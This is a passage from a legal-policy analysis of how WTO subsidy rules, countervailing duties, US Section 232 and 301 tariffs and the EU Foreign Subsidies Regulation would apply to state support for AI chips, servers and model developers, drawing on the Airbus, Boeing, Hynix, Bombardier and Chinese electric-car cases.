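The €200 million chip bonus in the sample package is a prohibited subsidy. The firm gets the money only if every chip its data centre uses is made domestically, so a complainant can prove the case from the contract. The package-wide safety tests do not change this, and a public morals defence would fail for the reasons it failed in DS623. A security defence would also be weak, since the firm sells to ministries and the public and the package has no stated military purpose.

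The other four measures do not require exports or the use of domestic goods. The loan comes closest to a banned export subsidy because the firm repays it from sales of its next model, many of which may be abroad. But under the A380 ruling, an expectation of foreign sales is not enough to trigger the ban. It is also unclear whether a ban written for goods covers the export of an online service.

The government could keep most of the bonus's effect by changing the condition. The firm designs its own chips, so the government could pay it €200 million to manufacture them in the country, and a foreign government would then have to prove harm. Other conditions that governments might attach to AI support sort as follows:

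| Condition | Position under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Build the data centre or chip factory in the country | Allowed, on the reasoning of the 777X appeal |
| Use only domestic chips | Banned |
| Use any chips, with a bonus for domestic ones | Banned, as in DS623 |
| Use chips from the country or from listed allies | Probably outside the ban, but likely to breach the GATT duty to treat trading partners equally |
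| Use chips that meet a security standard | Allowed, unless in fact it works as a requirement to use domestic chips |
| Earn a set share of hardware sales abroad | Banned |

Some existing subsidies already test these rules. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the Chinese provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese AI chips. Centres that used Nvidia's chips did not qualify. With the full discount, a centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock and would otherwise pay 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save about 219 million yuan (some $30 million) a year.

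If the report is accurate, the discount looks like a banned subsidy. Chinese chips reportedly need more electricity for the same work, so China might argue that the discount only offsets the extra cost, but Article 3 does not allow that defence. The condition would be hard to prove, because local officials can apply it without publishing it. A complainant would have to rely on power bills, refused applications and accounts from data-centre operators, few of whom would want to testify against their own government.

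China would also be defending the sort of condition it attacked in DS623, where it told the WTO that subsidies contingent on using domestic goods "remain prohibited", as Kanth (2026) reports in *US slams WTO after losing major clean energy dispute to China*. The United States would be in an awkward position too, because China could reply that foreign chips were a security risk and use the American argument that no panel may review such a claim.

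China has also applied its position from DS623 to India and the EU. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports that in February 2026 China obtained a panel against Indian incentives for batteries, car components and electric vehicles, which China says favour domestic goods. In April it objected to the European Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would tie some public support to "Made in EU" requirements. The EU argued in DS623 that purely economic aims fall outside the public morals exception, so it would struggle to use that exception to defend a "Made in EU" rule.

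## Proving harm to a foreign competitor

A foreign government can challenge the chip bonus in the sample package without showing that the bonus hurt anyone, but it has to prove harm to challenge the loan, the shares or the free computing time. Article 5 of the SCM Agreement recognises three kinds of harm: injury to the complaining country's domestic industry, loss of benefits it was entitled to expect from other members' trade concessions, and serious prejudice. The injury test concerns a country's home market and mostly matters for countervailing duties. Boeing and Airbus sell worldwide, so their governments relied on serious prejudice.

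### Which losses count

Article 6 lists the market effects that can amount to serious prejudice. Those relevant to AI hardware are:

- The subsidy displaces or impedes the complaining country's exports, either to the subsidising country or to a third country. Displacement means that subsidised sales replace existing ones. Impedance means that they block sales that would otherwise have grown.
- The subsidised product significantly undercuts the complaining country's product on price.
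- The subsidy significantly holds down prices in a market, or causes significant lost sales there.

The complaining government must compare the subsidised product with a "like product", meaning one that is identical to it or closely resembles it, and the two must compete in the same market. In the Airbus case, the adjudicators examined single-aisle, twin-aisle and very large aircraft separately. Adjudicators would have to sort AI servers in the same way, since a machine for training large models may not compete with one that runs small models in a hospital.

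Some less familiar parts of Article 6 could make AI complaints harder to win. A government that relies on shifts in market share normally needs at least a year of data, which is longer than some models stay competitive. The same provision compares the subsidised product with a "non-subsidized" one. The EU used this wording against Boeing, and the Appellate Body accepted that panels should consider whether the complainant's own product is subsidised. Most large economies now support their chipmakers, so nearly every respondent could raise the point. Article 6 also rules out displacement claims where the complaining government restricts exports of the product. The United States requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries, so it would struggle to complain that subsidised Chinese chips had displaced American ones there.

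The subsidy must also cause the harm, through a "genuine and substantial relationship of cause and effect". It need not be the only cause, but adjudicators must not attribute losses to it that other factors explain. They usually compare the actual market with a counterfactual, an estimate of how the market would have looked without the subsidy.

### Would Airbus have launched the aircraft?

The United States offered two explanations of how launch aid hurt Boeing. One was that cheap financing let Airbus cut its prices. The original panel rejected this, and the United States did not appeal. The other was that without launch aid, Airbus would not have had the aircraft to sell. The United States won the case on this argument, and the WTO's 2018 report on Airbus goes through it again step by step.

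The panel first considered the decision to launch an aircraft. Gary Dorman, an economist working for the American side, simulated the cash flows of six hypothetical aircraft programmes with and without launch aid. The panel concluded from his work that launch aid made a company more likely to go ahead with a programme.

Next, the panel looked at the share of development costs that government launch aid had covered, which was 90–100% for the A300 and A310, up to 90% for the A320, and 60–90% for the A330 and A340. It found that without this aid, Airbus could not have launched these aircraft as designed and when it did.

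It was harder to show that the A380 depended on launch aid, because the aid covered at most 33% of its cost. Airbus's business case suggested that the project might have been viable without aid, although the panel said it "by no means" proved this. But Airbus had learned to build large aircraft on earlier subsidised programmes, and without those programmes it could not have borrowed enough for the A380. The Appellate Body agreed in 2011 that launch aid was "either directly or indirectly" a precondition for the launch.

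Finally, the panel considered what the aircraft market would have looked like without subsidies. In the two scenarios it found plausible, Airbus did not exist as a competitor between 2001 and 2006. In two others, which it thought unlikely, Airbus was much weaker and sold fewer models. According to the *Statement by the United States at the June 1, 2011 DSB Meeting* (2011), the EU had conceded that an unsubsidised Airbus could not have launched the A300, A310 and A340 by that period. On this basis, the panel could treat the sales Airbus won from Boeing as an effect of the subsidies.

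By the time of the A350, Airbus was an established company with other ways to raise money. The compliance panel considered more money from suppliers, cost cuts, asset sales, new shares, cash reserves and borrowing. It concluded that Airbus could have gone ahead without the new loans, but "only by a narrow margin" and probably with a slower schedule or a less advanced aircraft.

The EU objected that the panel's middle case, a late or inferior A350, was speculation because such a plane would not have been worth building. The United States answered that, if so, Airbus would not have launched the A350 at all without the loans. Any government that defends support for a national champion faces the same problem, because insisting that the project had to be fast and first-rate makes its money seem to have mattered more.

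### How NASA research became lost Airbus orders

The EU's case against Boeing depended on when Boeing got its technology. The original panel found that NASA and Pentagon research money had sped up the development of technologies used in the 787, such as those for a composite fuselage.

NASA ranks technologies on a scale from 1, a basic scientific principle, to 9, a proven system in operation. Its programmes helped Boeing develop risky ideas to about level 6, where engineers demonstrate a prototype. Private firms often underinvest at these stages because many ideas fail. The panel also found that the money went to the areas with the greatest commercial promise, including technologies that would cut airlines' operating costs.

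The panel then asked what Boeing would have done without the research money. It thought Boeing would have either launched the same aircraft significantly later than 2004 or launched a less advanced one on time. In both cases, Boeing could not have offered the 787 in 2004 with deliveries promised from 2008, so the panel did not have to choose between them. Airbus had lost orders from Qantas, Ethiopian Airlines, Icelandair and Kenya Airways to the 787. Third World Network reports that the panel also found that the research money had held down prices for aircraft with 200 to 300 seats.

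Neven and Sykes think this counterfactual was incomplete because it changed Boeing's behaviour but not Airbus's. If the 787 had come later, Airbus might have delayed the A350 too. Their objection is good and would apply more strongly to AI, where developers time their releases and set their prices with one another in mind.

*Adverse Effects of Technological Innovation under WTO Subsidy Rules* also objects that this reasoning may be too broad and leaves research subsidies particularly open to challenge. Successful research produces better products, which take sales from competitors, so under this approach the most effective research support is also the easiest to link to harm.

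### Harm through prices

Washington State's tax break, by contrast, lowered the tax rate on Boeing's revenue, so each sale was more profitable and Boeing could use the gain to offer a discount. The reduction saved just under $100,000 on a $50 million aircraft. A saving that small could decide a sale only when the competing offers were already very close in price, and the adjudicators found harm only in price-sensitive sales campaigns for single-aisle aircraft.

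USTR argued on appeal that the tax cut was not a genuine and substantial cause of the lost sales, and that the panel had not checked whether the saving covered the whole price gap between the rival bids. Neither argument overturned the panel's finding.

Subsidies that did not depend on sales were harder to link to prices. A company can spend such money on discounts, dividends or a new office. The compliance panel required proof that the money had changed Boeing's prices. The EU appealed against that requirement, but the compliance round ended without a finding that this kind of subsidy had caused Airbus to lose sales.

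### How long a past subsidy keeps working

A subsidy's effects may continue after the subsidy expires. To decide when a loan's benefit has run out, adjudicators spread that benefit over an expected life. For launch aid, the EU's consultants proposed measuring that life by either the term of the loan or the years in which Airbus expected to market the aircraft. The subsidy for one version of the A330 expired before the EU's compliance deadline under one method and after it under the other. The compliance panel did not choose between the methods.

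A subsidy's effects can also carry over to later products. The compliance panel found that the A350 drew heavily on experience from the A380. It gave much less weight to the A300 and A310, because the A350's systems mostly came from newer aircraft.

The dispute over the 787's head start shows how hard it is to date the end of an effect. The United States had until September 2012 to comply, so the EU had to show that the head start lasted beyond then. The two sides' estimates, as the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2019) records them, were far apart:

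| | What happened | Without subsidies, US estimate | Without subsidies, EU estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2004 | by April 2006 | as late as 2012 |
| First delivery promised for | 2008 | 2010 | as late as 2016 |
| First delivery made | 2011 | about 2013 | as late as 2019 |

The compliance panel looked only at the launch. It rejected the EU's claim because it found it implausible that, without the subsidies, Boeing would have waited until after the September 2012 deadline to launch. The Appellate Body reversed that decision. Airlines pay most of the price on delivery and often choose the manufacturer that can deliver sooner, so an early delivery date can take sales from a rival long after launch. Even on the dates the United States argued for, Boeing would have made its first delivery after the deadline.

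But the Appellate Body could not determine how long the head start had lasted, so after fourteen years nobody had established when Boeing would have delivered the first 787 without subsidies. The EU's estimates relied partly on average development times for many different technologies, and the two companies' engineers disagreed about the rest.

### What would an AI developer have done without the money?

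The Airbus argument is weakest where private capital is abundant. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. South Korea's programme of about $390 million for model developers, if shared equally among its five teams, comes to $78 million each, or about 0.2% of that round. The A380 was a difficult case even at 33%, and no panel would believe that a company with OpenAI's private funding would have cancelled or delayed a model without $78 million.

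The Boeing argument is more promising because it depends on what the public money paid for as well as on its size. If a developer given free time on a state supercomputer would otherwise have rented equivalent machines, it has only saved money, and a complainant has to prove that the saving lowered the developer's prices. If commercial suppliers had a six-month waiting list, the free time brought the work forward by up to six months. If the free time supported research that no investor would fund, the developer might never have done the work without it.

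Some AI developers cannot raise much private capital. A developer that can raise only $100 million privately would get 44% of its budget from a $78 million grant, a larger share than launch aid contributed to the A380. Governments that back such firms also tend to put this dependence in writing. In the A350 case, the panel cited statements by British officials, a British government appraisal and the European Commission's decisions approving the aid as evidence that Airbus would have struggled without it. A future complainant could similarly use a minister's statement to parliament that a model "would not exist without public support".

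A subsidised second-tier developer may not take many sales from anyone, which makes harm hard to prove. Firms that need public money to compete are often too weak to beat the leaders, and the money rarely makes the difference for firms strong enough to do so. Airbus was an exception because decades of aid turned a weak company into a strong one. A subsidised second-tier firm is most likely to take sales from another second-tier firm, perhaps one whose government spent less.

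The speed of AI development makes harm even harder to prove. Suppose free computing time lets a firm release a model in March instead of September. The direct effect ends in September, when the unsubsidised version would have appeared. The firm may sign customers in those six months who stay for years, and what it learns may help it build the next model. But a complainant would have to trace these effects through several generations of models, while rivals copy the firm's techniques and hire its staff. The A350 panel discounted the older aircraft for a similar reason.

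These problems are smaller for chips and servers than for models. A chip takes years to design and stays on sale for several more, and a large server order can be delivered over a long period. A server is also clearly a good, while the status of an online model is less clear. The first AI complaint about serious prejudice will therefore probably concern hardware.

### A lost server contract

Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to buy €50 million of AI servers. A Canadian company bids €50 million, but the national champion from the sample package wins with a bid of €46 million. Canada considers a WTO complaint.

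Canada could argue that the share purchase paid for the discount. The government overpaid by €200 million. If servers make up a quarter of the champion's sales, €50 million of the overpayment can be allocated to them, which is 5% of a year's server sales of €1 billion. For this contract, 5% is €2.3 million, less than the price gap of €4 million. If the overpayment is spread over five years, the amount falls below €0.5 million. Canada would also have to show that the champion used the money to cut its prices, as the EU struggled to do with Boeing.

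The free computing time offers a better argument if the champion used some of it to design its newest chip. Suppose that the chip was ready a year early as a result, and that the bank insisted on a level of performance that the older chip could not reach. Canada's case would then resemble the one about the 787. It would need evidence on each of these points:

| What Canada has to prove | Evidence |
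|---|---|
| The two servers competed for the same order | The bank's specifications, shortlist and test results |
| The subsidy reached the server | Usage logs from the state supercomputer and the chip team's design files |
| The champion would not have had the chip in time without it | Board papers, the original design schedule, offers from private investors, and prices and waiting times for commercial computing |
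| The head start still mattered | The date of the order, the promised delivery dates and the champion's plans for older and newer chips |
| The chip decided the contract | The bank's scoring sheets and testimony from its buyers |
| The Canadian company would otherwise have won | The ranking of all bidders and their ability to deliver |
| The lost sale was significant | The size of the order compared with the market, and any follow-on orders |
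| Nothing else explains the loss | Records of the Canadian company's own delays, faults, subsidies and export restrictions |

The Canadian company can supply some of this evidence, and the bank may be willing to help. But the usage logs and board papers belong to the other side, and without them Canada probably could not prove that the subsidy brought the chip forward.

Even if Canada proved everything else, its claim could fail because of how the bank ranked the bidders. When Boeing won an order, Airbus was usually the only other candidate. But if the bank had ranked an American server maker second, the subsidy would have taken the contract from that company, and Canada would have no lost sale to complain about.

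## Imposing countervailing duties

Canada would have an easier case if the national champion sold its subsidised servers in Canada instead of Brazil. The Canadian company could then ask its own government for a countervailing duty, and Canadian officials would decide whether to impose it. They would have to show that the subsidised imports were injuring Canadian producers, but they would not have to show what the champion would have done without the money, a question that took up many years of the aircraft cases.

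### From petition to duty

The SCM Agreement sets the outline of the procedure, and each country fills in the rest in its own law.

| Step | What happens | Limit under the SCM Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Domestic producers submit evidence of a subsidy, of injury and of a link between them. | Supporters must make at least 25% of domestic output, and more than half of the output of the producers that take a side. |
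| Investigation | Officials invite the foreign government to talks, then send questionnaires to it and to the exporters. | Recipients get at least 30 days to answer. |
| Subsidy rate | Officials divide the benefit by the sales it supports. | The case ends if the rate is below 1%, or 2% for a developing country. |
| Injury | Officials examine import volumes, prices and the state of the domestic industry. | The case ends if imports are negligible. For a developing country, this normally means under 4% of all imports of the product. |
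| Provisional duty | Importers pay or post security while the case continues. | Not within 60 days of the opening, and for four months at most. |
| Final duty | Customs collects the duty on each import. | Within a year normally and 18 months at most. The duty may not exceed the subsidy. |
| Review | Officials check whether the duty is still needed. | It ends after five years unless they find that subsidy and injury would probably continue or return. |

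In the United States, the Commerce Department measures the subsidy, and the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, decides on injury. The commission makes a preliminary injury decision within 45 days of the petition, and most cases end a little over a year after filing. In the European Union, the European Commission does both jobs and has nine months to set a provisional duty and thirteen to set a final one.

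Petitioners often struggle to find evidence. Governments are supposed to report their subsidies to the WTO, but according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026), only 73 of 166 members (44%) had filed their 2025 reports by the end of October 2026. The share for 1995 was 77%.

If a government refuses to answer the questionnaire, officials may decide on the "facts available", meaning whatever evidence they have. In the sample package, suppose the state supercomputer's logs show that the firm used a tenth of its €500 million of free time to design server chips. That adds €50 million to the server subsidy. If the government withholds the logs, officials might attribute all €500 million to servers, and the firm would have to explain why that is wrong. Missing logs therefore hurt the side withholding them in a duty case, whereas in a WTO case they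 would probably have defeated Canada's claim.

The Appellate Body held in 2014 that officials must choose facts that reasonably replace the missing information and may not use the rule to punish. The resulting duties can still look punitive. In April 2025 the Commerce Department set countervailing duties of more than 3,400% on some Cambodian solar producers that had stopped cooperating.

### The rate on the sample servers

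Suppose the firm sells its servers with the new model installed, so that part of the €2 billion loan counts towards them, and that these sales bring in half of the model's revenue. Officials could then attribute half of the loan's first-year benefit of €160 million to the servers:

€80 million ÷ €1 billion of server sales = 8%

An importer that buys €500,000 of servers would owe €40,000 in duty. The SCM Agreement encourages governments to charge less if a smaller duty would be enough to remove the injury, but does not require them to.

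With €1 billion of sales, the 1% threshold is €10 million a year. The share purchase would equal exactly that, because a quarter of the €200 million overpayment is spread over five years. That wouldn't justify a case by itself, but officials add up all the subsidies on a product, and the loan and shares together come to 9%. The chip bonus is the only measure in the package that WTO rules ban outright, but it would probably add nothing if the data centre only runs online services, so the duty might not offset it at all.

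### Memory chips from Hynix

The closest precedent for AI hardware is the rescue of Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker that nearly collapsed when chip prices crashed in 2001. A state-owned bank refinanced Hynix's bonds, a state insurer backed its export credit, and its creditors, including privately owned banks, lent it more money and swapped debt for shares. Hynix's American and European rivals, which the crash had also hurt, petitioned for countervailing duties.

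In August 2003 the United States imposed a countervailing duty of 44.29% on Hynix's chips, and the EU imposed one of 34.8%. The United States calculated a subsidy rate of 0.04% for Samsung, which had not needed a rescue, and charged it no duty.

Korea challenged both duties at the WTO, mainly over whether the state had directed the private banks to join in. A panel ruled against the United States in February 2005 for lack of evidence. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in June, and the American duty survived, because the panel had tested each piece of evidence separately when the American case depended on all of it together. In the EU case, a panel upheld most of the findings that the state was responsible for the financing, but faulted part of the benefit calculation and the treatment of other causes of injury. The EU redid its analysis and lowered the duty to 32.9%. Lawyers still use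 that panel report, which is among the authorities cited in DFAT's *Australia's Executive Summary* (2026), an Australian government filing in the dispute over Chinese electric cars.

Hynix survived the duties. It had a factory in Oregon and opened another in China with a European partner, and the duties on Korean chips did not cover chips made there. Both duties had ended by 2008. The company, now SK hynix, is a leading supplier of the fast memory that AI chips need. A government could take this as proof that it should rescue its champion and accept the duty, but a struggling AI developer may not have a large product line in worldwide demand, as Hynix did.

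### Bombardier's C Series

In April 2017 Boeing filed a petition against the Canadian company Bombardier's C Series, a new airliner with a little over 100 seats. The province of Quebec had put $1 billion into the programme, and the Canadian and British governments had lent money for its development. Delta Air Lines had ordered 75 of the aircraft in 2016, and Boeing said subsidies explained their low price.

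The Commerce Department largely agreed. In December 2017 it set a countervailing duty of 212.39% and a further 79.82% for dumping (selling abroad below the home price or below cost). Together the duties would have nearly quadrupled the price of each aircraft.

Neither duty took effect. On 26 January 2018 the trade commission voted 4–0 that the imports neither injured American industry nor threatened to. Boeing had not offered Delta a new aircraft of that size, so it was hard to argue that Boeing had lost the order. No C Series had yet arrived in the United States, so the case rested almost entirely on predictions.

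Bombardier had already agreed, in October 2017, to give Airbus just over half of the programme for no cash. The two companies planned to assemble aircraft for American customers in Alabama, which would have kept those aircraft outside a duty on Canadian imports. The takeover closed in July 2018, and the aircraft became the Airbus A220. Boeing's petition was not the only reason for the sale, because Bombardier was also short of money. But Boeing had tried to stop a small subsidised competitor, and its largest competitor ended up with a majority stake in the aircraft. Canada also dropped a plan to buy 18 Boeing fighter jets.

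A developer or chipmaker considering a petition should first examine the injury test closely. The subsidy rate was very high, but it did not change the outcome because the two companies had not competed for the sale.

### Chinese electric cars

The EU's case against Chinese electric cars is the largest recent one. The Commission opened it in October 2023 without a petition, which the SCM Agreement allows in special circumstances. Several German carmakers opposed the case because they make cars in China, sell there, or both. The Commission found a threat of injury rather than existing injury.

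The final duties took effect at the end of October 2024 for five years, on top of the ordinary 10% car tariff. KrASIA's *The unstoppable rise of China made cars in Europe* lists 7.8% for Tesla's Shanghai factory, 17% for BYD, 18.8% for Geely, and 35.3% for state-owned SAIC and companies that did not cooperate. Other cooperating companies got 20.7%. The gap of almost 15 points between the last two rates shows roughly how much not cooperating can add to a company's duty, although a state-owned company may also have received more support. China responded with trade investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products.

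China's WTO challenge, DS630, is still at an early stage. China asked for consultations in November 2024, but the panel was not in place until October 2025. USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* records that both sides asked for much more time to write their submissions, and that the panel does not expect to finish before the second quarter of 2027. By then the duties will have run for about half of their five years. The two sides have agreed to send any appeal to arbitrators. The United States, a third party, is mostly concerned with the definition of a public body. In its July 2026 summary, USTR criticizes the test China relies on, which comes from Appellate Body reports that USTR calls "erroneous".

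An exporter can avoid a duty by promising to raise its prices, which trade lawyers call a price undertaking. The Commission published guidance on such offers in January 2026, and according to CMS's *Electric vehicles from China*, an offer must remove the injury at least as effectively as the duty. Volkswagen was the first to succeed, for the Cupra Tavascan, which it builds in Anhui, China. Catalan News' *EU lifts tariffs on Seat's Cupra Tavascan after deal with Volkswagen* (2026) reports that the total tariff on the car fell from 30.7% to 10% from 11 February. In return, Volkswagen accepted a minimum price and a limit on imports, and promised to invest in electric cars in Europe. In late September, BMW was still negotiating over its Chinese-made electric Mini and paying a tariff of about 31%, according to 凤凰网's *宝马CEO：中国车价格难以理解* (2026).

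Price undertakings are better for exporters than duties. On a car worth €30,000 at the border, a 20.7% duty sends €6,210 to the EU budget. If the carmaker raises its price by that amount instead, European buyers pay about the same and the carmaker keeps the money. This helps explain why China's commerce ministry calls the January guidance a "soft landing" for the dispute, as China Daily's *Sino-EU vehicle trade deal benefits both* (2026) reports.

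The duties have not kept Chinese cars out. Rhodium Group's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026) found that imports were still accelerating a year and a half later. One reason is that the duties cover only fully electric cars and those with a small engine to recharge the battery. Imports of other hybrids from China rose from 107,000 in 2024 to 302,000 in 2025. The Commission has since turned to quotas. *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU's provisional measures* (Li, 2026) reports that China may send 192,000 hybrids under a quota that lasts up to 200 days from 1 December 2026. This is equivalent to 350,000 a year, about 16% above the 2025 level. The quotas also apply to Britain, Japan, South Korea and others, so they do not depend on a finding about Chinese subsidies.

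### What a duty can reach in AI

A country such as Canada can impose countervailing duties on AI chips, servers, robots and devices imported from a subsidized national champion, but not on online access to the champion's model or on its sales in Brazil. If the duties make the champion's servers more expensive in Canada, the champion may try harder to win sales in Brazil.

Which imports a duty covers depends on how the order describes the product. The American order on Hynix exempted memory modules already fitted to motherboards if the importer certified that nobody would remove them. AI chips often cross borders inside finished servers, so a duty on chips alone would miss many of them. A duty that also covered servers would raise the question of which country a server comes from if it has Chinese chips and Korean memory and was assembled in Mexico.

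It may also be hard to find a petitioner. A company that designs chips in California and has them made in Taiwan would have to persuade officials that design alone makes it a domestic producer. Cloud companies and model developers are powerful customers that buy a very large share of the world's AI chips and gain from low prices. Their opposition does not count when officials test support for a petition, unless they also produce the chips, but the European Commission may refuse a duty that would clearly harm the wider EU economy.

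Countervailing duties apply only to imports, so they cannot offset subsidies that help firms sell in their home market. China, for example, discounts electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers at home. Duties are therefore most useful to a country that is a large market for hardware and still has producers to protect.

### When the money comes from another state

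Much AI infrastructure now depends on foreign state money, such as the Emirati investment in a French data-centre campus. The SCM Agreement is poorly suited to such funding. Article 2 requires a subsidy to be specific to firms "within the jurisdiction of the granting authority". If China lends cheaply to a factory in Indonesia, the factory is outside China's jurisdiction, and Indonesia has granted nothing.

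The EU tried to close the gap by treating the host country as the source of the money. It first did this in 2020 with Chinese-owned glass-fibre plants in Egypt, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted the method in 2024. It then did the same with Indonesian stainless steel, where the Commission argued that Indonesia had "proactively sought" or "induced" the Chinese support. The countervailing duties on that steel ranged from 0 to 21.4%, according to Vietnam Steel's *WTO Recommends EU Align Trade Measures on Indonesian Stainless CR Flats* (2025).

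Indonesia challenged this in DS616, and the panel ruled against the EU on 2 October 2025. ELP's *European Union* (2025), a summary by an Indian law firm, explains that the panel read Article 1 as a single, exhaustive list of what counts as a financial contribution and of when a government is responsible for someone else's conduct. The list does not include inducing another state to pay. ELP (2025) also notes that the panel did not decide whether anyone may impose countervailing duties on cross-border subsidies at all. The EU appealed on 25 November to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the report is not binding.

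Governments that host foreign investment liked the result. Australia, citing Japan, had told the panel that states routinely finance energy and infrastructure projects abroad and that most of these projects should not count as subsidies from the host (DFAT, *Third party oral statement of Australia*, 2024). But it is also reasonable to worry that, if the rules don't cover cross-border support, a state can avoid duties by building its champion's factory in a friendly country. *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel* (Rubini, 2026) calls the panel's reading of the subsidy rules cautious and correct, but objects that the panel allowed in general international law on when a state is responsible for others' acts, which could widen the rules later. Indonesia seems to have had the better case on the text, which leaves the gap for negotiators to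 fill.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department dropped a regulation that had kept it from counting most cross-border subsidies when setting countervailing duties, and in 2025 it counted Chinese support for solar factories in Southeast Asia.

For AI, the outcome depends first on what the foreign money builds. The campus in France will sell computing, a service rather than a good, so a countervailing duty could not apply to it. If a Gulf state fund gave a French server factory a below-market loan that saved it €20 million a year, and the factory sold €400 million of servers a year, the Commerce Department could treat the loan as a 5% subsidy from the Gulf state. Under the DS616 panel's reasoning, it could not treat the loan as a French subsidy just because French ministers had invited the fund. Free land or cheap power from France would still count as French support.

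### American tariffs that need no subsidy finding

The United States now relies more on two other laws, both of which let it impose tariffs without measuring a subsidy.

| | Countervailing duty | Section 232 | Section 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Tariff Act of 1930 | Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Trade Act of 1974 |
| What officials must find | A subsidy, and injury to American producers | Imports that threaten national security | An unfair foreign practice that burdens American commerce |
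| Who decides | Commerce Department and trade commission | The president, after a Commerce Department report | The US Trade Representative, under the president's direction |
| Limit on the rate | The size of the subsidy | None | No fixed limit |
| Duration | Five years, renewable | Until the president ends it | Four years, unless an industry that benefits asks for more |

Section 232 is the broader of the two in practice because presidents have interpreted "national security" to include the health of whole industries. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, exempting chips for American data centres, among others. The aircraft investigation that led to the talks ordered in July also falls under Section 232, so Washington can now threaten a tariff on Airbus without proving anything about launch aid.

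Section 301 is more relevant to AI because it allows fees and restrictions on foreign services as well as tariffs on goods. In October 2025 the United States began charging port fees on Chinese-built ships under this law, then suspended them a month later as part of a truce with China. A similar fee on a subsidised foreign model sold to American customers is legally conceivable, but a countervailing duty is not. A Section 301 investigation can also cover a practice's effects worldwide, including sales that American firms lose in third countries.

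These powers are faster and much less predictable. A subsidising government can estimate its exposure to a countervailing duty and lower it by charging a market rate, but no change to a loan's terms guarantees relief from a Section 232 tariff. WTO rulings have not stopped the United States from using these powers. It lost a panel case in 2020 over its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, appealed and kept the tariffs, as it also did after losing over its Section 232 steel tariffs. The threat of such tariffs seems to push other governments to cooperate. In October 2026 the United States and 14 partners pledged to work together against overproduction of electric cars and chips, and Law360's *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction* notes that some of those partners were themselves targets of a related American tariff investigation.

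## Using European controls on foreign subsidies and state aid

A subsidised developer that sells only online access will never pay a countervailing duty, but it can still face a subsidy case in the European Union. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation covers support from non-EU governments, and state aid law covers support from member states. Both apply to services, and competitors can raise concerns directly with the European Commission.

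### When the Foreign Subsidies Regulation applies

A foreign subsidy has the same three elements as a subsidy under the SCM Agreement, except that the financial contribution must come from a non-EU state and benefit a firm active in the EU. The state does not need jurisdiction over the recipient. If an Emirati state fund lends at a below-market rate to a data centre in France, the Commission can examine the loan as Emirati support. This avoids the problem the EU had with Indonesian steel.

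Firms must report large deals in advance and wait for clearance. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which reviews the regulation's first three years, gives the thresholds. A takeover must be reported if the target has at least €500 million of turnover in the EU and the parties have received more than €50 million from non-EU states in three years. A bidder for a public contract must file if the contract is worth at least €250 million and the bidder, with its main subcontractors and suppliers, has received at least €4 million from one non-EU country. The €50 million and €4 million thresholds cover all financial contributions, including a government's purchases at a normal price. The Commission later decides which contributions are subsidies.

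The Commission can also open a case on its own initiative in any sector, with no minimum size. It can demand a filing for a smaller takeover or tender before the parties complete it. By mid-2026 it had used this "call-in" power only once, for motorway tenders in Croatia in November 2025.

### How the Commission judges distortion

The Commission has to show that a subsidy could improve the firm's position in the EU and thereby harm competition there. This is far easier than proving serious prejudice, because potential harm is enough and the Commission does not have to identify a lost sale. The regulation treats some subsidies as especially likely to distort the market, including unlimited state guarantees, money that directly finances a takeover, and support that lets a firm submit an "unduly advantageous" bid. It treats subsidies of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to distort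 the market.

The Commission's guidelines on these tests, published on 9 January 2026, distinguish support aimed at a firm's EU business from support with no set purpose, such as a capital injection into the parent company. For the second type, the Commission considers whether the firm could move the money into its EU business. For a tender, according to the Maltese law firm Mamo TCV, it checks whether the firm used the subsidy in preparing its bid, whether the bid is unduly advantageous, and whether something other than the subsidy explains the advantage.

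The Commission may then weigh the distortion against the subsidy's positive effects. According to its *Commission publishes Foreign Subsidies Regulation Guidelines*, it considers how severe the distortion is and whether the same benefits could arise without that distortion. Firms told the Commission's review that this test means little to them so far because no decision shows how it works. It is also unclear whether safety conditions would count as a positive effect.

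If the distortion outweighs the benefits, the firm can offer commitments or the Commission can impose its own measures. The Commission can make the firm share infrastructure, license technology, sell assets or undo a merger. It can also require the firm to repay the subsidy to the foreign state with interest. WTO panels have ordered repayment only once.

### The decisions so far

| Case | Subsidies at issue | Result |
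|---|---|---|
| Emirati telecoms group e& buys PPF Telecom | Unlimited state guarantee, grants, loans | Approved September 2024. The guarantee goes, and e& keeps its finances separate from the EU business. |
| Abu Dhabi's oil company ADNOC buys the German chemicals maker Covestro | Unlimited state guarantee, capital increase | Approved November 2025. The guarantee goes, and Covestro licenses certain patents to others. |
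| Chinese retailer JD.com buys the German chain Ceconomy | Cheap finance, tax relief, grants | Approved with conditions, announced November 2026. |
| Lisbon metro line | Grants, tax relief and overpaid contracts for a Chinese train maker | Approved April 2026. The lead bidder replaces the Chinese supplier with a Polish one. |
| Trains in Bulgaria and a solar park in Romania | Suspected support for Chinese-linked bidders | Closed in 2024 after the bidders withdrew. |
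| Scanner maker Nuctech and wind turbine maker Goldwind, both Chinese | Suspected grants, tax relief and cheap finance | Own-initiative investigations, still open in July 2026. |

The Commission had received 273 merger filings by the end of May 2026 and opened in-depth investigations into only three. It also received 5,150 submissions related to tenders and opened four in-depth investigations. It has not yet blocked a takeover under the regulation. Bidders' withdrawals suggest that some would rather lose a contract than disclose their finances.

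None of the cases in the Commission's review concerns AI, cloud computing or chips. The closest is a French tender for computers and workstations, where the buyer excluded a bidder in 2025 for not completing its filing. The e& case is probably a better guide to AI, since Gulf states also finance data centres, and a state guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing for any purpose.

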